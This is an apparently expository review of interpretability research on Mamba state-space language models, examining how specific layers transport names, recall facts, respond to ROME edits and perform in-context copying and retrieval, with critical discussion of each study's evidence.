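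The result is strong evidence that layer 39 transports the name. The edit affects one vector at one position. Every other layer still processes a prompt about Lucas, and layer 39 still receives "Lucas" at the name's position. If other layers carried enough information about the name to the end of the prompt, the answer should have stayed "Lucas". General damage to the model cannot explain why it ranks a name the experimenters chose above "Lucas".

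Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that layer 39 stores names linearly, meaning that each name corresponds to a fixed vector that can be added or removed regardless of the rest of the prompt. They expected this because the SSM updates its state by addition. The experiment supports the conclusion for the SSM's input, but its evidence about the state is less direct. The time step and B also depend on that input, so swapping the name changes both what the layer writes to the state and how strongly it writes.

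With a separate average for each position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could test whether the layer also encodes where a name occurred. For instance, they inserted the average for "Martha" as third name where the second name should be. The first three positions turned out to be interchangeable. Either the circuit doesn't record their order, or it can compensate when the order is wrong. The paper doesn't determine which, but IOI doesn't require the model to record the order, because the answer depends only on which names recur.

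The fourth and fifth positions required a different test, in which Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the second "Lauren" with the original answer, "Lucas". "Lauren" is then the only name without a repeat, so it should become the new answer. Using "Martha" instead would have left Lucas, Lauren and Martha each occurring once, with no single right answer. The first three positions proved much more compatible with one another than with the fourth and fifth, so layer 39 receives "Lauren" in a different form the second time.

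### From the memory to the last token

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso next tracked the name after it had entered the state. After a given token, they replaced the layer's whole state, about 33,000 numbers, with the state from the corrupted run. Each state is calculated from the one before it, so the replacement also affects all later states.

When the corruption changes "Lucas", replacing the state right after "Lucas" has little effect, because the layer has not yet written the name. Replacing it after "and" or any later token, including the final "to", moves the answer towards "Martha". So the layer still depends on the stored name about 13 tokens later. If it had passed the name to another layer halfway, at "gave" for example, replacing the state after that point would have had no effect. The layer's convolution can't have carried the name to the end, since at the last token it reaches back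 only to "a" and "necklace".

The layer could still write the name to other positions, where later layers might read it. To check this, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched what layer 39 adds to the residual stream, one position at a time. Only the output at the last token mattered. This agrees with the earlier finding that the pruned graph loses little accuracy without layer 39's outgoing edges at other positions.

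That graph was already less accurate than the full model, so the small loss shows only that the selected circuit depends little on those edges. The full model might use them somewhat more. However, all the edges left out of the graph carry corrupted values, so any backup route would have to use the selected edges. The output-patching experiment used the full model and had the same result, which makes the conclusion fairly secure.

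What the layer writes at the last token is less certain. It could be the answer itself, in a form the model can turn directly into a prediction, or a signal that later layers still have to decode.

### What the earlier layers must have done

Mamba processes text from left to right, so at the first "Isaac" it can't use the fact that the name occurs again later. Layer 39 therefore can't mark Isaac as a wrong answer when it stores that first mention. It must store Isaac, Lucas and Lauren as equally possible answers, which fits the finding that the first three positions are interchangeable. The model can rule out Isaac and Lauren only after it has processed the second sentence.

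Ensign and Garriga-Alonso argue that layers before 39 must have started this work, because second mentions already look different when they reach layer 39. The layer's own convolution can't produce the difference by detecting the full stop between the sentences, because the full stop is out of its reach at the fifth name. They conclude that the convolution can't distinguish the fifth name from the third, since "and" comes before both.

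This argument has a gap, because the convolution also takes in the current token. Layer 39 picks up each name one position late, when the current token is "went" for the third name and "gave" for the fifth, so in principle it could use the verb to tell these two names apart. It could also identify the fourth name by the full stop two tokens before the "and" where it picks up that name.

The first three names are interchangeable even though different words follow them (a comma, "and" and "went"), which is some evidence that such neighbouring tokens are not the explanation. A cleaner comparison would use the template that begins "When Isaac, Lucas and Lauren arrived at the office, Lauren and Isaac gave". The second and fourth names there both have a comma before them and "and" after them, so the convolution covers the same tokens around each. If the model still represented the two positions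 differently, earlier layers would have to be responsible. The paper doesn't give separate results for each template.

The cross-talk search also supports earlier processing, since restoring layer 39 alone was never enough in that search. The combined evidence for earlier processing is good, although the argument from the convolution doesn't prove it.

It is less clear what the earlier layers mark. In every one of these prompts, the fourth and fifth names are repeats and also belong to the second clause. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge this when they describe the difference as one between the first and second "time (or sentence)". The two possibilities leave different amounts of work for layer 39. If the earlier layers mark a name as a repeat, they have already compared it with the names in the first clause. If they mark only that it belongs to the second clause, layer 39 may have to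 do the comparison itself. Its additive memory would allow a simple method, which is to write names from the second clause with the opposite sign:

Isaac + Lucas + Lauren − Lauren − Isaac = Lucas

This mechanism is hypothetical, and the experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out. A prompt with a new name in the second clause would help distinguish the two cases, because a layer that marks repeats would leave the new name unmarked, while one that marks the clause would treat it like the other names.

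Layer 39 seems to take some part in the selection. In their summary diagram, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso treat the fourth and fifth positions as interchangeable, which implies that swapping names there works with averages from either one. Such a swap changes only the information layer 39 receives about the second clause, yet it changes which name the model rules out. But the earlier layers that feed into layer 39 at the final token may also help, by passing it information about which names to avoid.

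Information about the names therefore passes through layer 39 before reaching the output, but the choice among them depends at least partly on earlier layers.

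## Factual recall: patching, blocking and editing across layers

To complete "Michael Jordan professionally played", a model has to recognise the subject, find the sport in its weights and move the result to the last token. A single layer could dominate any of these steps. Sharma and colleagues looked for such layers in Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, numbered from 1, and ran most of the same tests on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They found that some ranges of layers matter far more than others. They found no single layer that plays the role for facts that layer 39 of Mamba-370m plays for names, but several of their experiments could not have revealed one because they changed ten layers at a time.

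### Restoring the original subject

The first experiment used 400 facts from six relations: the city a place is in, a country's capital, a person's occupation, an athlete's sport, a company's headquarters and the company behind a product. For each fact, Sharma and colleagues randomly chose another subject from the same relation that had a different answer. They ran the model on the prompt with the swapped subject and restored the residual stream from the original run, at one token and one layer at a time.

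The indirect effect was high in two places. The *early site* is the last token of the subject ("Jordan" in the example), in the early and middle layers. The *late site* is the last token of the prompt ("played"), in the later layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues had already found in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that the subject's tokens matter in the middle layers of transformers.

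This kind of patch always produces high values at the late site, so the early site is more informative. Restoring the vector at "Jordan" alone can bring back "basketball", although the rest of the run is still about Pelé. By those layers, the vector must contain enough information to determine the answer. The patch would work whether the vector contains the sport itself or only the player's identity, from which later layers could look up the sport.

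Sharma and colleagues then restored the parts of the layer separately. The SSM outputs had strong effects only at the late site, as attention does in GPT models. The gate had very weak effects, which were larger at the early site. The complete layer output had strong effects at both sites. No part of the Mamba layer behaves like the feed-forward blocks in Pythia-2.8b, which matter at the early site but not at the late one.

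These component patches restored ten neighbouring layers at once, so they can't show whether a single layer accounted for most of the effect. Sharma and colleagues report that restoring just one layer in Pythia barely produced a visible pattern, and Zhang and Nanda found only a fairly weak single-layer peak in GPT-2 XL. Patching a window of layers is still useful. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read charts from images, points out that neighbouring layers can share a representation, in which case patching one layer underestimates how long the information stays recoverable.

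Averaging over facts can also hide differences between them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts one by one in GPT-J, a transformer with 28 layers. The average effect was largest in the early layers, but many individual facts peaked elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20. If facts vary as much in Mamba, a broad band in the average could consist of many narrow peaks at different depths, and one layer might still dominate the recall of an individual fact.

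Mamba seems to treat some relations differently from others. For each of 26 factual relations, Sharma and colleagues replaced the model's computation from the subject's vector to the answer with one linear function plus a constant, estimated from five examples. The replacement gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. It did badly in both models when a relation had many possible answers.

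### The jump after layer 46

At the last token of the prompt, restoring the stream has almost no effect up to layer 46 and nearly full effect from layer 47 onward. Each patch changed only one layer, so the depth of this transition is fairly precise. The result suggests that layer 47 delivers the answer but does not establish it.

But restoring the stream after layer 47 also restores what earlier layers wrote, while later layers still read memories of the swapped subject. The jump therefore marks the depth at which the restored information outweighs what later layers add about the swapped subject.

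Suppose that five layers bring information about the subject to the last token. Each adds 2 to the log-odds of "basketball" against "soccer" if the subject is Jordan and subtracts 2 if it is Pelé. Suppose also that the model considers only these two words. Restoring the stream after each of the five layers in turn would give these results:

| Stream restored after | Log-odds of "basketball" | Probability of "basketball" |
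|---|---|---|
| None of the five | −10 | 0.00005 |
| Layer 1 of 5 | −6 | 0.002 |
| Layer 2 of 5 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Layer 3 of 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Layer 4 of 5 | 6 | 0.998 |
| Layer 5 of 5 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Each of the five layers raises the log-odds by the same amount, but the probability jumps from 0.12 to 0.88 at the middle layer. Sharma and colleagues measured probabilities, so the jump they found could also come from a similarly gradual build-up across layers.

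The average over 400 facts rises sharply, which suggests that the information arrives within a fairly narrow range of layers for most facts. If different facts reached the tipping point at very different depths, the average would rise gradually. Sharma and colleagues also found a sharper separation between earlier and later layers in Mamba-2.8b than in Pythia-2.8b.

To see which parts of the layers were involved, they restored the stream while holding the SSM outputs at the same token to their corrupted values. At the last token, this greatly reduced the recovery when they restored the stream at layers 47 to 50. The restored stream already includes the outputs of the layers below it, so the SSM outputs that made the difference must come from the layers just above.

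This is weaker evidence of transport than it seems. The subject tokens carry information about Pelé with or without the cut, so the layers above the restored one can't get information about Jordan from them. Those layers' SSM outputs can depend on Jordan only through the vector restored at the last token. Each layer processes that vector on its main path and also uses it to compute Cₜ, which sets what the layer reads from memory. The cut removes both effects and substitutes outputs from a run that favours "soccer". It shows that the layers just after the jump still respond to the restored information, and that their response supports the correct answer.

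At the subject's last token, the cuts mattered in earlier layers. Up to about layer 27, resetting the complete layer outputs reduced recovery most, followed by resetting the gate and then the SSM. Restoring the residual stream at this token still worked until about layer 46, although the cuts had little effect in the later part of that range. The vector at the subject therefore seems nearly complete by layer 28 and remains useful for many layers afterward. The result is compatible with information moving to later tokens in higher layers, because those tokens can still read from a layer's memory when its output at the subject has been cut.

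Sharma and colleagues also conclude that the output projection plays the largest role at the early site. They subtracted the effects of restoring the SSM output and the gate from the effect of restoring the complete layer output, and a large effect remained. But a layer multiplies the SSM output by the gate, so their separate effects need not sum to their joint effect. If both are 1 in the original run and 0 in the corrupted run, restoring only one gives 1 × 0 = 0, while restoring both gives 1. Subtraction would then attribute the whole effect to the output projection, even though its matrix is the same in both runs.

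### Blocking information from the subject

To test transport more directly, Sharma and colleagues took 700 facts from the same six relations and replaced the convolution's input at chosen tokens with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This prevented both the convolution and the SSM from passing on anything specific about those tokens. They again did this in windows of ten layers, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer, so a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 counts as −50 per cent.

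Blocking all the tokens of the subject did the most damage in the early layers and again at layers 43 to 48. The early damage makes sense, since the model has to combine the tokens of a name like "Eiffel Tower" before it can recognise the subject. Sharma and colleagues interpret the later damage as a sign that information about the subject moves to later tokens at these layers.

Blocking only the subject's last token did little harm in the very early layers, probably because later layers could compensate, but performance dipped around layers 20 to 21. Sharma and colleagues infer that the model needs the complete subject by then to retrieve facts about it. Above layer 30, the damage followed the same pattern as when the whole subject was blocked but was weaker, perhaps because the last token often isn't the most informative one. In "Eiffel Tower", for example, "Eiffel" identifies the landmark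 much better than "Tower" does.

The layer numbers here are the centres of the windows, so a window around layer 43 reaches down to about layer 38, and one around layer 48 reaches up to about 53. If a single layer were responsible, every window containing it would show the damage, and the dip would be about ten layers wide. Several neighbouring layers of moderate importance could produce a similar dip. The experiment therefore identifies a band of layers but can't separate the effects of individual layers within it.

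Besides blocking transport, the method removes the main path's processing of the token itself, as corrupting the convolution inputs did in Mamba-370m. This could explain the dip around layers 20 to 21, since the cuts at the subject's last token showed that processing there still matters at this depth. It is a less convincing explanation for the dip at layers 43 to 48, where the same cuts had little effect. That later dip and the jump after layer 46 are the paper's best evidence for where the subject's information leaves its own tokens.

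### Cutting the link to the last token

Sharma and colleagues blocked the subject from all later tokens, so they couldn't tell whether the information goes straight to the end of the prompt or stops at a token in between. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, instead cut the connection between two chosen positions. Once a layer has computed its values of A, B and C, its SSM is linear, so its output at position t is a sum of contributions from t and all earlier positions. The contribution of an earlier position j is

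Cₜ Aₜ Aₜ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ xⱼ

Setting this term to zero removes j's direct influence on t through that layer's SSM and leaves j's influence on every other position intact. The equivalent operation in transformers is called attention knockout.

Sharma and colleagues had tried to subtract the same term in Mamba-2.8b, but the model could often still refer to the removed token because the convolution had already mixed it into the inputs of the next three tokens, whose contributions remained. Endy and colleagues argue that the simple version of the knockout is good enough because it reproduces patterns known from transformers. That seems reasonable where the knockout lowers the probability of the right answer, since the link must then have mattered. A weak effect is harder to interpret. In Mamba-370m, for example, layer 39 stores each name one token late, so a knockout limited to the name's own token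 would miss most of it.

Endy and colleagues used 672 facts from CounterFact, a standard set of factual prompts, choosing ones that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly. By default, they cut the link in nine consecutive layers. They tested the original architecture, which they call Mamba-1, with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and Mamba-2 in similar sizes. They also tested Falcon-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model, and several transformers.

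In every model, cutting the link from the subject to the last token did clear damage in the late-intermediate layers, at roughly 70 per cent of the model's depth. In a 64-layer model that is about layer 45, which agrees well with Sharma and colleagues' range of 43 to 48. The two studies used different facts and different interventions, so the agreement is useful evidence for the band, but both relied on windows of similar width. The effects of other tokens depended more on the architecture:

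| Tokens cut off from the last token | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers | Drop in late-intermediate layers |
| Words that state the relation | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Large drop in early layers, fading with depth |
| The last token itself | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little reliance | Little reliance |
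| First token of the prompt | Little reliance | Little reliance | Strong reliance |

Sharma and colleagues blocked the words outside the subject from all later tokens, while Endy and colleagues cut only the direct link to the last one. This difference may explain why their results for the relation seem to conflict, since Sharma and colleagues found that blocking in the early-middle layers of Mamba-2.8b lowered the probability by up to 50 per cent. Both results would follow if the relation words first pass information to one another, and the result reaches the last token in later layers. Leakage through the convolution could also contribute. In "Michael Jordan professionally played", the convolution mixes "Jordan" into the input at "professionally", so cutting off the relation words may also remove some information about the subject.

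Sharma and colleagues suggest that such different architectures treat the subject alike because a model that reads from left to right can't recognise a subject before its last token, and recognising it at that point is immediately useful. This explains why recall concentrates at one token, but not why it concentrates in one layer.

The closest test of single layers comes from Endy and colleagues, who varied the number of layers in which they cut the link, using windows of 1, 3, 5, 9, 12 and 15 layers. In both architectures, narrower windows had weaker effects and wider ones had stronger effects. If one layer were a bottleneck for the subject's information, cutting the link there alone should do nearly as much damage as cutting it in nine layers around it. Leakage through the convolution affects narrow and wide windows alike, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Other layers must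 either help carry the information or take over when one of them fails.

The layers don't contribute equally to factual recall, though. The narrow windows produced short surges at particular depths, which Endy and colleagues took to mean that specific layers are more critical. Window width also matters in small models, because a nine-layer window covers 37.5 per cent of the 24-layer Mamba-130m. Neither Endy and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues tested factual recall in Mamba-370m, so the contrast with layer 39 may come from the choice of model as well as from the task.

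In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, removing the last token's influence on itself in the final layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Using a window of one layer, Endy and colleagues traced this rise in Mamba-1 to the last layer alone. They found it surprising and did not explain it. The last token's influence on itself moves no information between tokens, so the result is little help in locating where the model retrieves or transports the fact. The models also already got all of these facts right, so any change that shifted probability toward their top prediction would have had the same effect.

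Endy and colleagues also asked which channels within a layer carry the subject's information. They ranked channels by how slowly their memory fades, using the learned part of Aₜ, and knocked out either the slowest third or the fastest third. Knocking out the slow channels had almost the same effect as knocking out all the channels, while knocking out the fast ones had little or no effect. This is plausible because a channel whose memory fades quickly may lose the subject before the last token. Endy and colleagues call this analysis correlational, but it suggests that only some of the channels in the layers involved transport a fact.

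None of these experiments replaced the SSM state itself. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) searches that state for facts that a model needs only as an intermediate step. For example, a prompt about the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle requires the model to infer "Washington" without writing it. The paper reports representations of such concepts in the recurrent states of Mamba models. In Mamba-2, a readout from the states of 63 layers recovered these concepts better than readouts from the residual stream in every group of tests. This doesn't prove that the model uses them, and a readout from 63 layers can't show that any one layer is special. But patches to the residual stream and to layer outputs may miss part of the information the model stores about a subject.

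### Editing a fact in one layer

If a fact were stored in one layer, changing that layer's weights should be the way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to do this in transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns an output, the value, for each input, the key. To make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", it takes the matrix's input at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron" as the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that leads the model to say "England" while changing other predictions as little as possible. Finally, it adds a correction to the matrix:

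new W = W + (v\* − W k\*) uᵀ, with uᵀ k\* = 1

For the key k\*, the correction adds the vector v\* − W k\*, which replaces the old value W k\* with v\*. For any other input k, it adds the same vector multiplied by the number uᵀ k. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose u so that this number is small for most other inputs. The correction is the product of one column and one row, so it has rank one.

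Sharma and colleagues used ROME to edit 2,000 facts from CounterFact at each layer, in three matrices: the one that feeds the convolution and SSM, the one that feeds the gate, and the output projection. They scored each edit on efficacy (the new answer becomes more likely than the old one), generalization (the same holds for rephrased prompts) and specificity (facts about similar subjects don't change). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which falls sharply if any one of them is low.

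Edits to any of the three matrices scored well over a range of early to middle layers, and edits to the output projection scored best. Edits to the gate's matrix failed suddenly at some middle layers, and Sharma and colleagues describe them on their project page as unpredictable after layer 30. Edits to the matrix that feeds the convolution and SSM worked poorly in early layers. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to poor generalization in the paper, but to poor specificity on the project page. In Pythia-2.8b, edits to the feed-forward blocks also succeeded at a range of layers.

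The success of an edit at any one of these layers shows only that changing that layer can override whatever the rest of the model contributes, not that the layer stores the fact. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing can predict the best layer to edit. For each of their 652 facts in GPT-J, they measured the effect of restoring the feed-forward outputs around a layer and the success of a ROME edit at that layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13).

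Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact. The choice of layer then explained less, 58.5 per cent on average over all combinations, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They write that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They suggest that a transformer accumulates information gradually across layers, so an edit at one layer can override what several others have added.

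Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adapted alignment techniques to find the best edit to a language model's internal representations at a given location. In one example where the evidence for a location had looked strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model for the same behaviour. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

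In Mamba, the layers where ROME fails may be more informative than those where it succeeds. When ROME edits the gate's matrix or the output projection, generalization and the overall score fall for edits after about layer 43. Either edit changes the vector at the subject's last token, and a later layer must then carry that change to the end of the prompt. If the model moves the subject's information there in roughly layers 43 to 48, an edit above that range comes too late, regardless of where the model stores the fact.

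## In-context copying in pretrained Mamba models

A single Mamba layer has the parts to link "Potter" to the "Harry" before it and to retrieve "Potter" later, so copying is a good task for finding out whether there is a single-site bottleneck.

In Mamba-130m, one layer makes the link and also does most of the final retrieval. Results for larger models are more mixed, and most come from multiple-choice questions and dictionary look-ups rather than plain copying. Nobody appears to have tested copying layer by layer in Mamba-370m, where layer 39 dominates IOI.

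### Layer 17 of Mamba-130m

*Towards Universality* contains the most direct test, on Mamba-130m, which has 24 layers, numbered here from 0 to 23. The prompts were random tokens in the pattern A B … A, which the model should continue with B. In the corrupted version, a different token replaced B. The two As were 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens apart, with 128 random sequences for each condition.

They replaced one layer's SSM state just before the second A with the state from the corrupted run. They let the change reach the output by any route except through the SSM states of other layers. This technique, called path patching, measures a component's contribution along chosen routes while the other routes keep their original values. The table gives the average change in B's logit for the three layers that stood out.

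| Tokens between the two As | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.63 | −9.65 | −2.02 |
| 16 | −0.54 | −8.09 | −1.81 |
| 32 | +0.79 | −8.73 | −1.48 |
| 64 | −2.18 | −10.16 | −0.99 |
| 128 | −1.94 | −8.44 | −0.66 |

A fall of 8 in B's logit cuts its odds against a token with an unchanged logit by a factor of about 3,000. Layer 17's effect is at least that large at every distance. Layer 20's effect falls from about a fifth of layer 17's to less than a tenth as the distance grows. Layer 12 seems to contribute only at distances of 64 and 128 tokens. Its effect there is larger than the scatter among the layers that seem irrelevant, one of which raised the logit by 1.32 at a distance of 32, but confirming it would require repeating the test with new sequences.

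The paper reports the change in B's logit but not the replacement token's logit or B's logit in the intact model, so readers can't calculate a normalized logit difference or tell whether patching layer 17 alone fully shifts the model to the corrupted answer. Path patching also blocks a layer's effects through other layers, so a layer that helps by supplying something for another layer to store looks irrelevant. The small values for most layers show that their memories don't deliver B directly to the output, but the model may still need those layers for copying.

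### The off-by-one motif

The researchers then traced B backwards through layer 17. They first patched the input to that layer's SSM, one position at a time. Patching the position directly after B lowered B's logit by 9 to 17, while patching any other position they tested changed it by no more than about 0.5.

Next they patched the values that enter the layer's convolution. When the corrupted prompt had a different B, patching at B's position lowered the logit by 9 to 15. When it had a different first A, patching at that A's position lowered the logit by 8 to 11. Patching at the position after B had almost no effect in either case. So the information about A and B is still at their respective positions when it reaches layer 17, and the layer's convolution combines it one position after B. For example, in "Harry Potter smiled", the layer would write the pair into its memory at "smiled".

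*Towards Universality* calls this delay the off-by-one motif. Layer 39 of Mamba-370m applies the same shift to names. The architecture doesn't require the delay, since the convolution at "Potter" already covers both words. In a transformer, the induction head reads from the position of "Potter" itself.

Changing the first A lowers B's logit almost as much as replacing B does, even though B is still in the prompt. The layer must therefore use A to find B rather than simply carrying forward whatever it has stored.

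The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their ranking. At a distance of 32, patching the single SSM input after B lowered the logit by 16.8, while replacing the whole later state, which contained the trace of that input, lowered it by only 8.7. These drops should be similar, and the most likely explanation for the difference is that the two experiments used different random sequences.

Other work has found similar displacements. *LaTIM* (2025) estimates how much each token contributes to a later one. In its maps of copied text, the strongest contributions lie beside the diagonal in both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. These maps are estimates made without intervening on the model. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that, in small Mamba models trained only on associative recall, the layer 0 convolution moves information about a key to the next key,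 past the value in between.

### A retrieval layer and a one-layer circuit

There is good evidence that layer 17 of Mamba-130m performs most of the final retrieval, with a smaller contribution from layer 20. Finding the layer that performs this step doesn't settle whether the whole circuit is in that layer.

There is also some evidence for a one-layer circuit, because both steps that move information between token positions use layer 17's convolution and SSM. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) shows that one layer with both components can be enough for a related task. A one-layer Mamba learned to predict symbols from random Markov chains, which requires estimating from the preceding symbols how likely each symbol is to follow another. Without the convolution, one layer failed however wide it was, and the model needed two. Adding a convolution to a transformer also made one layer sufficient for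 this task.

A pretrained model is a harder case, though. Layer 17 of Mamba-130m has 17 layers before it and six after. The earlier layers write to the residual stream that layer 17 reads, and they may put each token into the form that lets the stored A match the second A. To show that layer 17 does all the transport, someone would have to corrupt the token cross-talk in the other 23 layers and check that the model still copies. *Towards Universality* doesn't report that experiment.

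Similar recurrent states don't establish that Mamba is copying. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared Mamba's recurrent states at matching positions of repeated sequences and found them highly similar, which the paper takes as a sign of effective pattern recognition. But at matching positions the model has just read the same tokens, so its states would contain similar recent inputs even if it never used them to copy.

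### Gathering and aggregating

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied retrieval in much larger models. Their main test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The model has to answer with a letter from A to D, so it must both identify the right answer and find the letter beside it in the prompt.

They describe a mechanism with two steps:

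1. *Gather.* Each answer option ends with a line break. A gather head collects the tokens of the option, including its letter, into the vector at the line break.
2. *Aggregate.* In a later layer, an aggregate head at the last token of the prompt gives the most weight to the line break of the right option and brings its contents forward, so that the model can output the letter.

The word "head" comes from transformers. For Mamba-1, Bick and colleagues treat each channel of a layer as a head, because each channel has its own memory. Mamba-2 has fewer and larger heads. Researchers can plot and mask the weights that an SSM gives to earlier inputs, much as they do with attention weights.

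Gathering resembles what the convolution does in layer 17 of Mamba-130m, since both put a label and its content into one vector before the retrieval. The difference may be the length of the text to be combined. A typical multiple-choice option consists of the letter, a full stop, two word pieces and a line break, so a convolution over four positions ending at the line break covers the full stop but not the letter. An SSM would then have to do the gathering, in a layer before the one that aggregates. This could explain why one layer is enough to link and retrieve adjacent random tokens while multiple-choice questions need two, but nobody seems to have compared the two tasks in the same model.

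To find the heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers one after another from the end of each model. Scores on knowledge tests declined steadily, but MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable until they removed one particular layer, when it collapsed. They kept that layer and all earlier ones as a "minimal model". Removing single layers from this model showed that its last two were critical for MMLU. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, these are layers 35 and 36 of 64.

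They then silenced all but a few selected heads in those two layers. The table shows MMLU accuracy in per cent, where guessing gives 25. In the last three columns, all heads in the named layer or layers are silenced.

| Minimal model | Selected heads kept | Accuracy | No gather layer | No aggregate layer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B (Mamba-1) | 4 + 4 channels | 52.3 | 35.9 | 39.4 | 25.0 |
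| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 1 + 2 heads | 58.9 | 42.2 | 38.0 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 1 + 1 heads | 66.3 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 25.6 |

Eight channels in two layers of 8,192 channels each are thus enough for Falcon-Mamba to answer about half of the questions. Bick and colleagues also masked the selected heads so that gather heads could read only within an option and aggregate heads could read only the line breaks. Accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence that the heads work as described.

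According to the paper, removing one or two critical heads brings accuracy close to guessing in all three models, but its figures support this only for Llama. Falcon-Mamba keeps about 40 per cent of its margin over guessing when the gather layer is removed, and about 53 per cent when the aggregate layer is removed. Its accuracy falls to chance only when both are removed, so neither layer is a strict bottleneck by itself, even in the pruned model.

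### Pruned and full models

Pruning also makes concentration look stronger than it is. The minimal Falcon-Mamba lacks roughly its last 27 layers, any of which might have helped when layer 35 or 36 failed. The effect is visible even in Llama. Removing one aggregate head from its minimal model reduces MMLU accuracy to chance. In a separate test of retrieving a value from a dictionary of 20 entries, removing the same head from the full model lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 62 per cent.

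For the full models, Bick and colleagues ranked all heads by how much the removal of each one hurt accuracy on the dictionary task. They then disabled the top 10, 20 and 30 together:

| Heads disabled | Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | Llamba-8B, MMLU | Llamba-3B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 52.5 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 59.6 | 42.6 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 59.0 | 41.3 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 58.1 | 41.2 |

Llamba-8B is hardly affected. Bick and colleagues conclude that a state-space model spreads aggregation over many weak heads because its fixed-size memory makes each head less precise. The single-head results on the dictionary task are consistent with this. Removing Llamba-8B's most important head left accuracy at 38 per cent, and removing the fiftieth most important left it at 51 per cent, so there was no sharp divide between a few essential heads and the rest.

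This conclusion is uncertain, however. Llamba-3B, a smaller model of the same design, lost nearly 10 points when the first ten heads were disabled and little more after that, which suggests more concentration. The heads were also ranked on the dictionary task, and Llamba-8B may use other heads for multiple-choice questions. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and that word has often occurred earlier. Disabling ten heads raised Llamba-8B's perplexity on this task from 4.1 to 6.3, but raised Llama's only from 3.4 to 4.2. LAMBADA is closer to copying than MMLU is, and on this measure Llamba-8B depends on its top ten heads at least as much as the transformer does.

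Llamba's developers trained it to imitate Llama-3.1-8B, which further limits its value as evidence about Mamba. Its gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as Llama's. It probably inherited that location, so the location is weak evidence of where these functions would be in a Mamba model trained directly on text. Falcon-Mamba is the only pure Mamba model in the study trained on text without a transformer teacher, and the paper gives no results for disabling heads in the full Falcon-Mamba model.

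The prompt in the dictionary test ended in "is", either with or without a space after it. Leaving out the space makes the continuation unnatural, and the effects of single heads were then clear with dictionaries of 20 to 30 entries. With the space, similar effects appeared only with much longer dictionaries. Bick and colleagues suspect that retrieval is spread over more heads when the prompt is more natural. If so, how concentrated retrieval appears depends partly on whether the prompt ends in a space.

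The role of gathering and aggregating in copying remains an open question. The two-step description fits Mamba-130m well, but that evidence comes from a different task and a model about fifty times smaller.

### Retrieval in hybrid models

Some recent models combine recurrent layers with a few attention layers, which do most of the final retrieval. Zamba2-7B has about six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to earlier tokens in nine heads in layers 47 and 59. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3 to 34.9 per cent, while accuracy on knowledge tests stayed at about 70 per cent. The Mamba-2 layers were intact but couldn't make up for the loss.

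Zamba2-7B has only two sets of attention weights and reuses them at several depths, so a function can be concentrated in a few weights without being concentrated in one layer.

Bick and colleagues also built a version of Llamba-8B in which each layer had learned separately to imitate its Llama counterpart. It scored 64 per cent on the knowledge tests, against Llama's 69, but only 33 per cent on MMLU, against Llama's 67. They then put back the original Llama layers one at a time. Most replacements helped little or did harm, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU accuracy to 50 per cent, and restoring a single head from that layer raised it to 44 per cent. The recurrent layers had thus learned most of what Llama does, and much of what they lacked was in layer 17.

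Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed all attention from three hybrid models: RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6. Jamba's recurrent layers are Mamba layers, while RecurrentGemma uses a different recurrent design. The models had to find one sentence about San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. All three scored zero without attention, and giving them the text and the question twice didn't help.

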